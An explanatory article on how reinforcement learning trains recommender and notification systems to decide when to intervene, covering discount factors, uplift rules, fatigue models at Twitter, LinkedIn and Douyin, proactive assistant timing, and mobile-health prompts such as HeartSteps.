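# Recommender systems that decide when to intervene: reinforcement learning, user welfare, business goals and annoyance

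## What these systems do and how reinforcement learning trains them

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a collection too large to browse, such as videos, jobs, restaurants or discounts. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a model estimates how likely a user is to click, watch or buy each item, and the system shows the items with the highest estimates. Because the user has already opened the app, the system has to show something and decides only what to show.

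Some recommenders also contact people who have not asked for anything, for example by sending a notification, mailing a discount or suggesting a walk. An unrequested action meant to change what a person does next is an intervention. Unlike a video feed, a system that intervenes can choose to leave the person alone. Engineers at several large platforms now train systems to make that choice using reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from the rewards that follow a long sequence of actions.

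### One notification, now or later

Ana uses LinkedIn, and a colleague of hers has a work anniversary. The news is mildly interesting and can wait a day or two. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how LinkedIn's system at the time held such messages in a queue for each user and decided at fixed intervals whether to send the one at the top.

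To apply reinforcement learning, engineers model this situation as a Markov decision process. The state describes the situation at the moment of decision. Ana's state includes her last visit, her visits over the past week, the length of her queue and the number of notifications she has had in the past 24 hours. The actions are to send or not to send. Not sending is the null action, which here returns the message to the queue. After each action the system receives a number called the reward, and training pushes the system to accumulate reward. Yuan and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the user visited the site before the next decision point and 0 if not. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

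Each action also changes the next state. If the system sends Ana a notification, her count of recent notifications goes up by one, and the system uses the new count in its next decision. The Markov assumption is that the current state holds everything from the past that matters for the future. Whether this holds depends mostly on what the engineers include in the state. If they leave out the count of recent notifications, the policy can't distinguish the fourth message of the day from the first, however much it is trained.

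Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a user's history, with later rewards counted less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = the sum over t of γ^(t−1) · r_t

Here r_t is the reward after decision number t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a visit after the first decision counts as 1, a visit after the second as 0.9, and a visit after the tenth as about 0.39.

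The value of γ can determine whether the system sends Ana a notification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending one now raises the chance of a visit before the next decision by 5 percentage points, but the irritation lowers that chance by 1 point at each of the ten decisions after that. The discounted loss is about 1 point at γ = 0.5, so sending is better, but it is 5.9 points at γ = 0.9, so waiting is better.

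With γ = 0, a policy is myopic, meaning that it considers only the immediate response. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Twitter, shows that when the reward is an opened notification, a myopic policy always sends, whatever the content, because a notification has some chance of being opened only if it is sent. LinkedIn's system can earn a reward without sending anything, since Ana may visit unprompted. Even so, a myopic policy would send whenever a message raised the chance of a visit at all, and Yuan and colleagues expected such a rule to annoy people and reduce visits in the long run. O'Brien and colleagues note that the right γ may be very close to 1 for a company that wants its users still there in a year, but such a high value is hard to measure and to optimise.

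### What reinforcement learning adds

The older methods are supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples in order to predict a response, and the contextual bandit, which tries actions in described situations and learns which one gives the best result. Both assume that every visit is an independent draw from the same population. If Ana comes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, they treat her visits as if they came from three unrelated users. The description of Wednesday's visit may include how many offers she has already seen, but neither method models how the system's action on Monday affects her state on Tuesday. Reinforcement learning instead treats each user's visits, in order, as one trajectory.

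Many of the algorithms learn an action value, Q(s, a), which is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses one of these algorithms, fitted Q iteration, to choose adverts. Fitted Q iteration starts with a model of the immediate reward. It then computes a target for each logged step, equal to the reward received plus γ times the highest action value in the next state, and refits the model to those targets. Each pass carries consequences back by one decision. If a message on Monday leads Ana to ignore the one on Thursday, Monday's action value falls after a few passes.

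*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simple rule for acting on the values, used in Horizon, a platform that Facebook released in 2018. Horizon's notification policy subtracts the value of dropping a message from the value of sending it and converts the difference into a probability of sending, with equal values giving 50 per cent. A controller then adjusts a threshold to keep the volume of notifications near that of the previous system. In a live comparison, the new policy at first performed about as well as the old one, then improved as daily retraining added data from its own decisions.

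The first version of such a policy usually learns from logs, because deploying a half-trained policy would annoy users. The policy that was running when the logs were collected is called the behaviour policy, and its choices limit what the new policy can learn. If the behaviour policy almost always intervened after a busy day, the logs contain little data on the effect of not intervening then, and the learner may assign unrealistic values to actions that rarely appear in the logs.

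LinkedIn has since tried a different method, partly because training on action values proved unstable. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence model trained on logged states, actions and the returns that followed, so that it learns which action tends to go with which return. In use, the model first predicts what a good return would be for the user, then outputs the action that goes with it. It can send a push notification, show a quieter badge on the app icon, or do nothing. The rewards combine predicted clicks, actual visits and a penalty on volume. The penalty is meant to limit fatigue, which is the fall in a user's response, or the rise in opt-outs, caused by earlier interventions. Sessions rose by 0.72 per cent compared with LinkedIn's previous reinforcement-learning policy.

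*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app with over a billion users. The system decides whether to send a notification and when to make that decision again. Its return is a count of users becoming active minus a weighted count of users switching notifications off. In a live experiment, active days rose by 0.28 per cent and switch-offs fell by 1.9 per cent.

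These deployments show that, for notifications, it is out of date to describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as largely experimental and not widely deployed, as De Pasquale and colleagues did in May 2026. Their description may be fair for feed ranking, their main subject.

It is harder to say how much recommenders gain from optimizing for the longer term. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) compares supervised recommenders with one trained on the discounted return of a whole session. The supervised models were slightly better at retrieving the items in the logs, but the reinforcement-learning model scored highest on every estimate of long-term value. Those estimates rely on a model of user feedback, so they are predictions rather than records of what users did.

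### Strategic recommendations

Researchers at Adobe and their academic collaborators called this kind of system "strategic recommendations". In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) define the problem as an agent observing a user's activity over time and deciding when and how to interact, to pursue long-term objectives "both for the user and the business". Adobe Research had been building such systems to suggest places to visit, tutorials to watch, the next step in multimedia editing software, and adverts.

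The paper also lists several obstacles. People soon ignore adverts and emails that come too often, so a system has to intervene without annoying them. Before any user meets a new policy, a company needs a reliable estimate, from old logs, of how well it will perform. It also needs a way to deploy the policy without doing worse than the one it replaces. Users' tastes change with the season, and the logs often come from a time before there were any recommendations. If a theme park recommends the same tour to every visitor, the rides become overcrowded. The set of possible recommendations is large and keeps changing. Most systems also assume that users weigh gains and losses evenly, but people have cognitive biases, which the paper proposes to model.

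The designers partly addressed annoyance by penalising recommendations. In a simulation built from the routes of photographers around Melbourne, recommending a place carried a penalty equal to a fixed share of the reward, while the null action, recommending nothing, carried none. A myopic policy recommended something at every step. The policy that planned over the sequence recommended nothing on two of the first six steps in one run, and in the main comparison it earned a higher average reward, 0.42 against 0.32. But the designers set the penalty by hand, and the simulated users never grew tired of recommendations. The experiment therefore shows that a planning policy will recommend less often when recommendations are penalised, but not how large the penalty should be.

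The formal model also differs from the definition, which names two beneficiaries. The model's reward is 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and 0 otherwise, and the objective is the expected number of acceptances per user. The user's welfare therefore counts only to the extent that accepting recommendations reflects it.

### Click-through rate and lifetime value

Switching the focus from visits to users changes how performance is measured. Click-through rate is clicks divided by visits. Lifetime value here means clicks divided by visitors, or revenue divided by visitors where the data include revenue. Two hypothetical policies show how much these measures can differ.

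| | Visitors | Visits | Clicks | Click-through rate | Clicks per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Policy B | 100 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 18 |

Policy B has a higher lifetime value than Policy A despite its lower click-through rate. Lifetime value is click-through rate multiplied by visits per visitor, and Policy B gets three times as many visits per visitor while its click-through rate is lower by less than half. Click-through rate doesn't reflect this advantage because it takes the number of visits as given, even though the policy affects that number.

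Theocharous and colleagues illustrated the difference between short-term and long-term policies in 2015 with the example of a car maker's website. A myopic policy shows the discount immediately, and the visitor either takes it or leaves for good. A longer-sighted policy shows a finance offer first, then a deal on servicing, and finally the discount, so people return several times and, the researchers argue, more of them buy. In their toy example, the myopic policy gets 0.5 clicks per visit and 0.5 per user. The longer-sighted policy gets 6 clicks from 4 users over 17 visits, which is 0.35 per visit and 1.5 per user. The researchers take more clicks per user, their measure of lifetime value, to mean more revenue, but that follows only if a click is worth about the same under both policies. On logged offers from a bank, each training method did better on the measure it was designed to optimize.

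The discount factor also matters, because the table counts all clicks equally while the return gives later clicks less weight. Suppose that everyone under Policy B visits three times and that all 18 clicks come on the third visit. At γ = 0.9 those clicks count as 14.6, still more than Policy A's 10. At γ = 0.7 they count as 8.8, and training would favour Policy A.

### Engagement and welfare

Everything in that table is engagement, meaning measured use of a service (clicks, opens, time spent, visits). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop of platform staff and academics, defines engagement more narrowly, as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click or a like. It uses "retention" for the user's choice to come back to the platform. In these terms, Policy B gets less engagement per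 visit but makes up for it with higher retention.

Welfare is how well off the user is, by a stated standard. The standard needs stating because philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as how well a person's life is going for that person, and groups theories of it into those based on pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods. A company does not have to settle the dispute, but it does have to choose a standard, such as the user's own considered judgement of whether the messages were worth having.

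Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, judge each recommendation by whether accepting it leaves the user better off than the alternatives would have. In their example, a diner follows a recommendation to a celebrated restaurant across town, sits in traffic and ends up wishing for the café round the corner. The evening would still count as a success under an engagement measure. One of their rules subtracts the burden of the journey from the benefit of the outing and allows a recommendation only when the result is likely enough to be at least zero. Otherwise the system can suggest something safer or make no recommendation. They tested the idea on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real traveller's evening would have gone without the recommendation.

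By that standard, the car maker's patient policy looks less attractive. The car maker could have offered the discount on the first visit. A buyer who would have taken it that day, but had to come back twice before seeing it, has lost time and adds the same click to the total. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their own reward has the same general problem, because an opened notification does not guarantee that the user got any value from it. The reward can also miss a benefit. If Ana reads about the anniversary on her lock screen, smiles and puts the phone away, the message has done her some good, but LinkedIn's reward for it is zero.

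## Deciding whether to interrupt the user

When the reward is an opened notification, a myopic policy always sends, because users can't open a notification they never receive and the harm from annoying them comes later. Engineers first limited these policies with extra rules, then tried to assign a value to not sending.

### Caps and thresholds

The simplest rule is a daily cap. O'Brien and colleagues (2022) describe how Twitter sorted users into six types by how they responded to notifications and gave each type a daily limit. A cap limits annoyance but doesn't depend on what the messages contain. Someone following a breaking news event may want many notifications today and very few tomorrow, so a fixed limit will be wrong on at least one of those days. Until it reaches the limit, the system sends messages in the order they arrive, so a dull message in the morning can keep a better one from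 being sent in the afternoon.

Twitter's ranking model predicted the chance that a user would open a given notification, and a filter let the notification through only if the prediction exceeded a threshold set for that type of user. Engineers chose the thresholds by running live experiments at different values, which took so much work that they rarely repeated it. A change elsewhere in the system could therefore leave the thresholds wrong for a long time. For instance, a new ranking model may give the same notifications higher scores, so more of them pass. The threshold also stays the same whether the user opened the last six notifications or ignored them all.

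### The uplift rule

Caps and score thresholds both leave open whether the notification achieved anything. Someone who checks an app every hour will open plenty of notifications and would have visited anyway. Uplift, the difference an intervention makes compared with doing nothing, deals with this directly. Yuan and colleagues give the rule that LinkedIn used before it turned to reinforcement learning, which is to send the top message in the queue if

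[P(visit | send) − P(visit | not send)] / P(visit | not send) > τ

The first probability is the user's chance of visiting within a set time after a notification, and the second is the chance of visiting in the same time without one. Both come from a survival model, a statistical model of how long people take to do something. The threshold τ (tau) sets how large the relative gain has to be.

Dividing by the second probability affects who gets the messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a notification raises Ana's chance of visiting from 40 to 44 per cent. It raises the chance for Ben, who has almost given up on the site, from 2 to 4 per cent. Ana's gain is larger in percentage points, but her relative uplift is 10 per cent and Ben's is 100 per cent. With τ at 0.5, the system notifies Ben but not Ana. Ben may welcome the message if he forgot about the site, but if he drifted away because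 he was tired of it, he is the wrong person to notify.

At τ = 0 the rule is myopic again. A higher τ holds messages back in case a better moment comes, but training the survival model doesn't determine how high τ should be, so engineers usually tuned it with live tests. The uplift rule therefore measures the immediate effect properly but accounts for all later effects only through τ.

*A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) chooses which notifications to send so as to gain the most visits, while also increasing clicks and keeping the total number sent under a ceiling. It sends a notification if a weighted sum of the visits gained and the chance of a click passes a threshold, which is the same for all users. Because of the ceiling, the threshold rises when more good messages are competing to go out. It does not depend on how much users mind being interrupted.

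### Giving silence a value

O'Brien and colleagues tried to estimate the value of not sending a notification from how users behaved afterwards. Their data listed the notifications sent to each user and whether the user opened them. They summarised a user's recent history in one number, the streak. Three opens in a row make a streak of 3. If the user ignores the next notification, the streak drops to −1, and ignoring another takes it to −2.

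To measure the effect of a streak, the researchers split each user's history in half and used the first half to calculate the user's ordinary open rate. In the second half, they calculated a factor for each user type and streak by dividing the actual number of opens by the number that those users' ordinary rates predicted. If people on a streak of −3 opened 80 notifications where their ordinary rates predicted 100, the factor would be 0.8. Using each person's own rate matters because many people on long negative streaks always open few notifications. Even after this correction, open rates in all six user types were higher after a run of opens and lower after a run of ignores.

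The model then gives a value to each action. Let p be the chance that the user opens this message, with the streak factor included. Let V(s) be the expected number of opens from the next decision onwards if the user is then on streak s and the system acts well.

Value of sending = p × [1 + γV(streak after an open)] + (1 − p) × γV(streak after an ignore)

Value of silence = γV(current streak)

Sending nothing brings no immediate reward, but it leaves the streak unchanged and avoids the risk of being ignored again. Sending is better when p is above some threshold. The researchers computed and stored that threshold for every combination of user type and streak, so the live system only has to look it up. This resembles the old score filter, except that the threshold changes whenever the user opens or ignores something, and engineers can recompute the thresholds from logs without new experiments.

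In the second equation, silence leaves the streak unchanged, so a user who has ignored five notifications stays at −5 whether the system waits an hour or a month. If people recover when a system leaves them alone, as seems likely, the model undervalues silence for the users most tired of notifications.

### How much of the fatigue is real

Streaks of opened or ignored messages could predict whether a user opens the next one without affecting that choice. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything at weekends. This user has long streaks of both kinds, but sending less on Wednesday would not change what they open on Saturday. It was not possible to determine from the logs how common such cases were, because most of the data came from a policy that always sent a message, and the system had kept no record of decisions not to send.

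The researchers therefore added a factor κ (kappa), the fraction of the correlation that they were prepared to treat as causal:

adjusted streak factor = 1 + κ × (measured streak factor − 1)

Setting κ = 1 treats the whole correlation as an effect of streaks. At κ = 0, streaks have no effect, so staying silent has no benefit and the best policy is to send everything.

A small example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that only one more notification will follow the present one. It has a 30 per cent chance of an open, and γ is 0.9. An ignore now multiplies that chance by 0.8, and an open multiplies it by 1.1. If the system stays silent now, it can expect 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 discounted opens. If it sends a message whose chance of an open is p, it can expect

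p + 0.9 × [p × 0.33 + (1 − p) × 0.24] = 1.081p + 0.216

Sending is better only if p, the chance that the user opens the message, is above about 5.0 per cent. If one fifth of the effect is causal, rather than all of it, the multipliers become 0.96 and 1.02, and the threshold falls to about 1.1 per cent. A message with a 3 per cent chance of being opened is then worth sending, whereas it does net harm if the whole effect is causal.

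The threshold also depends on how long the effect lasts. If the original multipliers applied to the next five notifications instead of one, each with the same 30 per cent chance, the threshold for sending would be about 17 per cent.

### The Twitter experiment

O'Brien and colleagues could not estimate κ from their logs, so they tested several values on live users. The experiment ran for 33 days, and each user stayed under the same policy throughout, because a policy can look good for a week and then do worse. They compared these policies with the score filter and its hand-tuned thresholds. They also raised the daily cap by one or two for some groups, reasoning that the cap is less necessary when a policy evaluates each message.

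| Policy | Daily cap | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | unchanged | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
| Send everything | +1 | +22.10% | −14.40% | +0.46% |
| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Reinforcement learning, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Reinforcement learning, κ = 0.4 | unchanged | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
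| Reinforcement learning, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

The researchers preferred κ = 0.2, which sent fewer notifications than the score filter, had a higher open rate and brought in slightly more daily users. This is good evidence that some of the score filter's notifications gained Twitter nothing, but weaker evidence about the effect of κ. Daily users fell in the groups with the two larger values of κ, but those groups also had lower caps than the κ = 0.2 group, and the experiment does not separate the effects of κ and the cap. The gain of 0.20 per cent was also the best of three attempts and had the weakest statistical support of the six changes in daily users.

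The policy that sent everything produced the most daily active users, and raising the cap increased its lead. Suppose the score filter had sent 1,000 notifications and users had opened 100 of them. Based on the measured changes, sending everything under the same cap would have meant about 1,168 notifications and 103 opens, or 168 more notifications for 3 more opens. The κ = 0.2 policy would have meant about 942 notifications and 102 opens. Which policy is better depends on how much an ignored notification harms the person who gets it, and Twitter had no measure of that.

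The closest measure it had was reachability, the number of users who allow notifications. Reachability changed by 0.1% or less in every group, and none of the changes was statistically significant, since few people change that setting in any given month. Among the least active users, sending every notification brought relatively few extra opens, and the researchers thought the unopened messages might drive some of these people away.

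### Other ways of running out of patience

The Twitter model accounts for users tiring of notifications in general, but users can also tire of a particular message. The language-learning app Duolingo sends learners a daily reminder to practise, choosing from a set of pre-written wordings. Duolingo's engineers analysed about 200 million of these reminders and found that a wording was most persuasive when it was new to the learner, and that the advantage wore off.

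This is a problem for a bandit, which normally finds the best option and repeats it. In a 2020 paper, Yancey and Settles addressed it with a "sleeping, recovering" bandit. A wording's score drops after a learner sees it, then recovers over time. The engineers set the pace of recovery using the forgetting curve from Duolingo's model of how learners forget vocabulary. A wording sleeps when it does not apply, so a message meant only for Mondays sleeps on other days.

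The bandit's reward is a completed lesson. The engineers compared each wording only with others sent to the same type of learner, because raw lesson counts would have favoured wordings reserved for the keenest learners, who would have practised whatever they received. This comparison measures a kind of uplift, but relative to a different message rather than to no message. Duolingo reported that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often. The result supports the choice of wording but does not show whether a given learner should have had a reminder that day, because the bandit could not choose to send nothing.

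In a simulation of Melbourne by Theocharous and colleagues at Adobe, the system could recommend any of 88 places or recommend nothing. Each recommendation took away 0.2 of the reward, and recommending a place the user had already seen took away a further 0.4. The simulation used 7,246 routes derived from photographs. Nobody on those routes had received a recommendation, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond.

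The experiment started with a model of where a person goes next, given the places already visited. Each simulated user also had a "propensity to listen", θ (theta). If the user would have gone to the recommended place with probability P, the recommendation raises this to P^(1/θ), and the probabilities of the other places fall so that the total stays at 1. At θ = 1 a recommendation changes nothing. For a place with a 5 per cent chance of being next, θ = 10 raises the chance to 74 per cent and θ = 20 raises it to 86 per cent. The experiment used only these three values, so its tourists either ignored recommendations or mostly followed them. Real users are probably somewhere in between.

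A new user's θ is unknown, so the system keeps a probability for each possible value. It draws a value at random according to these probabilities, acts as if that value were correct, and updates the probabilities from what the user does. It makes new draws at longer and longer intervals to avoid constantly switching policies. The average rewards of 0.42 for the planning policy and 0.32 for the myopic one come from systems that learned θ this way. When θ was given from the start, the averages were 0.50 and 0.45, so the advantage of planning was twice as large when the system had to learn θ.

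In the run where the planning policy made no recommendation on two of the first six steps, each recommendation carried a penalty of 0.3. The policy recommended one place, then another, then nothing, and repeated the cycle, probably so that the first place would no longer count as a repeat. The myopic policy just alternated between two places.

Some users leave the first time something displeases them, rather than tiring gradually. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) analyses a system in which a single disliked recommendation ends the session.

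| | Chance that type 1 likes it | Chance that type 2 likes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Category B | 79% | 81% | 80% |

A myopic policy recommends category B every time, and users like 4.01 items on average before they leave. Recommending category A every time raises the average to 9.55. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the gap between the myopic and the best policy can be arbitrarily large. But always recommending A is much worse for type 2 users, who make up half the total. Nine in ten of them leave at the first recommendation, while type 1 users like 19 items on average before leaving, which raises the overall average. A system that plans ahead may therefore take a greater risk of driving people away than a myopic one if the people who stay are valuable enough.

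### Notification systems in 2026

Newer systems are better at timing, but they still measure annoyance with much the same signals as Twitter did. Douyin's system chooses when to reconsider as well as whether to send. Zhang and colleagues compared it over 14 days with a planner that used uplift estimates to fix each user's sending times before the day began. Fewer users revoked notification permission under the newer system, and choosing when to reconsider accounted for about half of that fall. It also cut the share of notifications arriving within 20 minutes of the previous one by 36 per cent and nearly tripled the share arriving after a gap of three to six hours.

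A change in how the system estimated future rewards also reduced the share of users who got more than 30 notifications in a day by 9.3 per cent, and the share who got none by about 4 per cent. The researchers class anything from 1 to 20 notifications a day as moderate, a range that covers very different experiences.

Douyin sometimes withholds notifications for reasons that have little to do with annoyance. A lightweight filter discards 79 per cent of the possible sending moments for inactive users, because these users seldom respond and the full calculation uses more than 50 times as much computing power per request. In the evening, the system becomes more likely to notify normally active users who have not appeared that day, and less likely to notify people who rarely appear. This makes sense if the aim is to add active days, since missing regular users are the most likely to add one. But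 it also means more notifications for people who may have chosen to spend a day away from the app.

Douyin's engineers can adjust the weight on revoked permissions without retraining the model, so they can choose how many revocations to accept for an extra active day. At LinkedIn, Ocejo and colleagues penalise the volume of notifications, so an interruption is counted before anyone has complained. The core results in *HGenPush* (2026), on the push system of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, are increases of 0.181 per cent in daily users, 1.577 per cent in click-through rate and 0.148 per cent in time in the app. All three measures could rise even if many recipients became more irritated.

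A revoked permission is a clearer sign of annoyance than an unopened notification, but it comes late. Users may put up with weeks of promotions because messages from friends arrive through the same channel. Those who revoke permission no longer count towards the open rate, so the rate can rise because the system annoyed them into opting out. An unopened notification is even harder to interpret, because the log entry is the same whether the user missed it, enjoyed reading it on the lock screen or was annoyed by it.

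### When an assistant should speak up

Researchers studying AI assistants have separated some of these cases by observing and questioning small groups of users. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 occasions on which a programming assistant offered help unasked. Programmers engaged with 53.3 per cent of the offers and ignored or didn't notice 34.7 per cent. The remaining 12.1 per cent disrupted them. The last two groups would have looked the same in a log of clicks, although only about a quarter of those cases were disruptions.

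Timing made a large difference to how often programmers engaged with the assistant's offers. They engaged with 73.1 per cent of offers that followed a change to several lines of code and 66.7 per cent of those that followed running the program. Engagement was poor when the assistant made an offer each time someone completed a block of code. In many of these offers, it only acknowledged the code and asked whether the programmer needed anything else.

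Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, found a similar pattern in ordinary work. They followed 15 professional developers for five days and logged 229 interventions by an assistant that suggested improvements to code quality. Developers engaged with 52 per cent of the suggestions that came after a commit, the step at which a developer saves a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62 per cent of the suggestions that came in the middle of a task, just after they had turned down an edit by the AI. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to timing. The first result fits that explanation, but the second is less clear, because a developer who has just rejected the assistant's work has another reason to dismiss its next suggestion.

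Even with good timing, an assistant has to decide how sure it should be that help is welcome before speaking. Let p be the probability that help is welcome, C₁ the harm of an unwanted interruption and C₂ the harm of a missed chance to help. Speaking is better when p × C₂ is greater than (1 − p) × C₁, which means when p is above C₁/(C₁ + C₂). If an unwanted interruption is three times as bad as a missed chance, the assistant should speak only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. *PRISM* (2026) applies this principle by estimating separately whether the user needs help and whether the user would accept it. The lower the estimated need, the more confident the system must be that the user would accept. *ProACT* (2026) treats silence as an explicit action in group conversations, and as the right one when the group is making progress or resolving its own difficulty.

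Training can greatly change the balance between missed chances to speak and wrong interruptions. In *When2Speak* (2026), a language model trained on examples of group conversation missed 52.1 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken and had a false-interruption rate of 4.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning brought both rates to about 20 per cent. If the assistant should speak at 20 of every 100 turns, and the false-interruption rate applies to the other 80, the model would miss about 10 chances and interrupt wrongly 3 or 4 times before reinforcement learning, and miss about 4 and interrupt wrongly about 16 times after it. Reinforcement learning therefore improves the model only if a missed chance is at least about twice as bad as a wrong interruption.

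Calculating these error rates requires assuming that each moment has a right answer. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) drops that assumption. It collects participants' own judgments of when an AI should have contributed to their unscripted conversations, and accepts more than one moment as correct. Where participants still disagree, the benchmark keeps the disagreement as real variation between people. A system tuned to the average answer would then interrupt some members of a group too often and others too rarely.

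A newer version of the daily cap also takes more account of content. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited how many optional questions an AI agent could ask during a customer-service task. It counted each question as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one unit if the question was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have found the answer itself. For example, the agent should ask for a shopper's size but look up a price that is on the product page.

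Across eight language models, limiting agents to one to three questions reduced the burden on users' attention by 36 to 73 per cent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden much less. A rule that weighed each question's estimated value against the burden of asking it made no difference on average in customer service. Having agents check each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by a further 13 per cent, with little loss of reward.

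A language model simulated the users in these tests, so the results do not show how real customers would have reacted. To test their measure of attention cost on people, the researchers showed annotators pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, which a count of interruptions would have scored equally, and asked which took more effort from the user. Excluding ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher attention cost 75 per cent of the time.

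## Prompts that serve a goal the user has chosen

Twitter and LinkedIn trained their notification systems on opens and visits, which benefit the company whether or not they benefit the user. Health apps use similar methods with a different reward. The user signs up to walk more, brush better or follow advice during pregnancy, and the system is rewarded when that happens. This should remove much of the conflict between what the user wants and what the system is trained to do.

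### Just-in-time adaptive interventions

Health researchers call such a system a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates its parts with a study of people trying to stop smoking. A decision point comes every two hours while the participant is awake. The system can then suggest an easy coping strategy, suggest a more demanding one, or send nothing. It bases the choice on tailoring variables, which are facts about the person at that moment, such as their self-reported stress. The proximal outcome is what a prompt should change soon afterwards, in this case whether the person has used a coping strategy in the past hour. The distal outcome is the goal itself, which is seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12.

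In reinforcement-learning terms, the tailoring variables are part of the state, and the proximal outcome is usually the reward. This reward is an imperfect proxy for the distal outcome, since someone can practise every coping strategy and still smoke. Designers accept the proxy because the distal outcome arrives only once, after many decisions, so the system can learn little from it about any one decision.

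### HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports its first trial, which followed 44 adults for six weeks. Participants picked five times of day, and at each one the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, randomises each decision rather than each person, so every participant provides many comparisons between sending a suggestion and sending nothing.

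On average, a suggestion added 35 steps (14 per cent) to the 253 that people otherwise took in the next half hour, an increase just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At the start of the trial, a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66 per cent. The six-week average was about a fifth of that, so little of the effect can have remained in the later weeks. Suggestions to walk added 271 steps at first and 59 on average, while suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect.

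*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm, built for the second version of HeartSteps, that learns when to prompt each person. Its state includes the user's location, the temperature, the steps taken in the past half hour and on the previous day, and how much the user's activity at that time of day has varied over the past week. The reward is the logarithm of the steps taken in the next half hour. When the sensors suggest that the user is driving, the algorithm treats the user as unavailable and sends no prompt.

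The state also contains a "dosage" variable, which represents the burden of recent prompts:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision point

With five decision points a day, one suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in a little under three days. The dosage approaches 20 for a user who receives a suggestion at every decision point, and a week without suggestions would lower it to about 3. Twitter's streak model did not include this kind of recovery. In the data from the first HeartSteps trial, people with a higher dosage responded less to the next suggestion and were less active afterwards.

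The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate what a prompt will cost later:

delayed cost = γ × (expected future reward after silence − expected future reward after a suggestion)

probability of sending = probability that the immediate gain exceeds the delayed cost

The second line is a probability because the algorithm can only estimate how much a suggestion helps this user. It keeps a range of possible gains, weighted by likelihood, and updates them every night. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the possible gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With no delayed cost, the algorithm would send a suggestion with a probability of 93 per cent. A delayed cost of 0.2 lowers this to 69 per cent, and a cost of 0.5 lowers it to 16 per cent.

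To calculate the delayed harm of a suggestion, the algorithm assumes that the suggestion affects the future only by raising the dosage. This is crude, but a fuller model would have more to estimate from one person's noisy step counts and would learn too slowly to be useful within a trial. In simulations based on the first trial, the algorithm obtained more reward than a myopic bandit for 29 of 37 participants. But the simulated users tired of suggestions according to the same dosage formula, so the result doesn't test whether the formula describes real people.

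### Why the probability never reaches 0 or 1

Liao and colleagues kept the probability of sending between 10 and 80 per cent at every available decision point. If the algorithm stopped prompting someone altogether, it could not detect that the person had become responsive again. The limits also make the logs more useful for evaluating other policies, because researchers often weight each decision by the inverse of its probability. A suggestion that had a 1 per cent chance of being sent could count a hundred times, so one unusual outcome might change the result. With a minimum of 10 per cent, a suggestion counts at most ten times.

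Collecting this information burdens the user, because even someone who is always available and never benefits will get a suggestion every other day on average. In the pilot of the second version, the estimated effect for one of the eight participants fell below zero, yet the probability of sending stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too high. Another participant responded well at first and began to tire around 10 July, but the algorithm kept prompting at nearly the old rate for about six days, until 16 July.

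Seven of the eight participants took more steps after decision points than they had in a first week without suggestions. The average increase was 125 steps per half hour. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the suggestions from the effects of the season or the enthusiasm of people who had just joined a fitness study.

### What later trials have changed

Xu, Chang and colleagues list three further HeartSteps trials in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026), which had 59 to 79 participants each and lasted six to twelve months. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the research team has dropped intervention options that did not work and has changed the reward in the latest versions.

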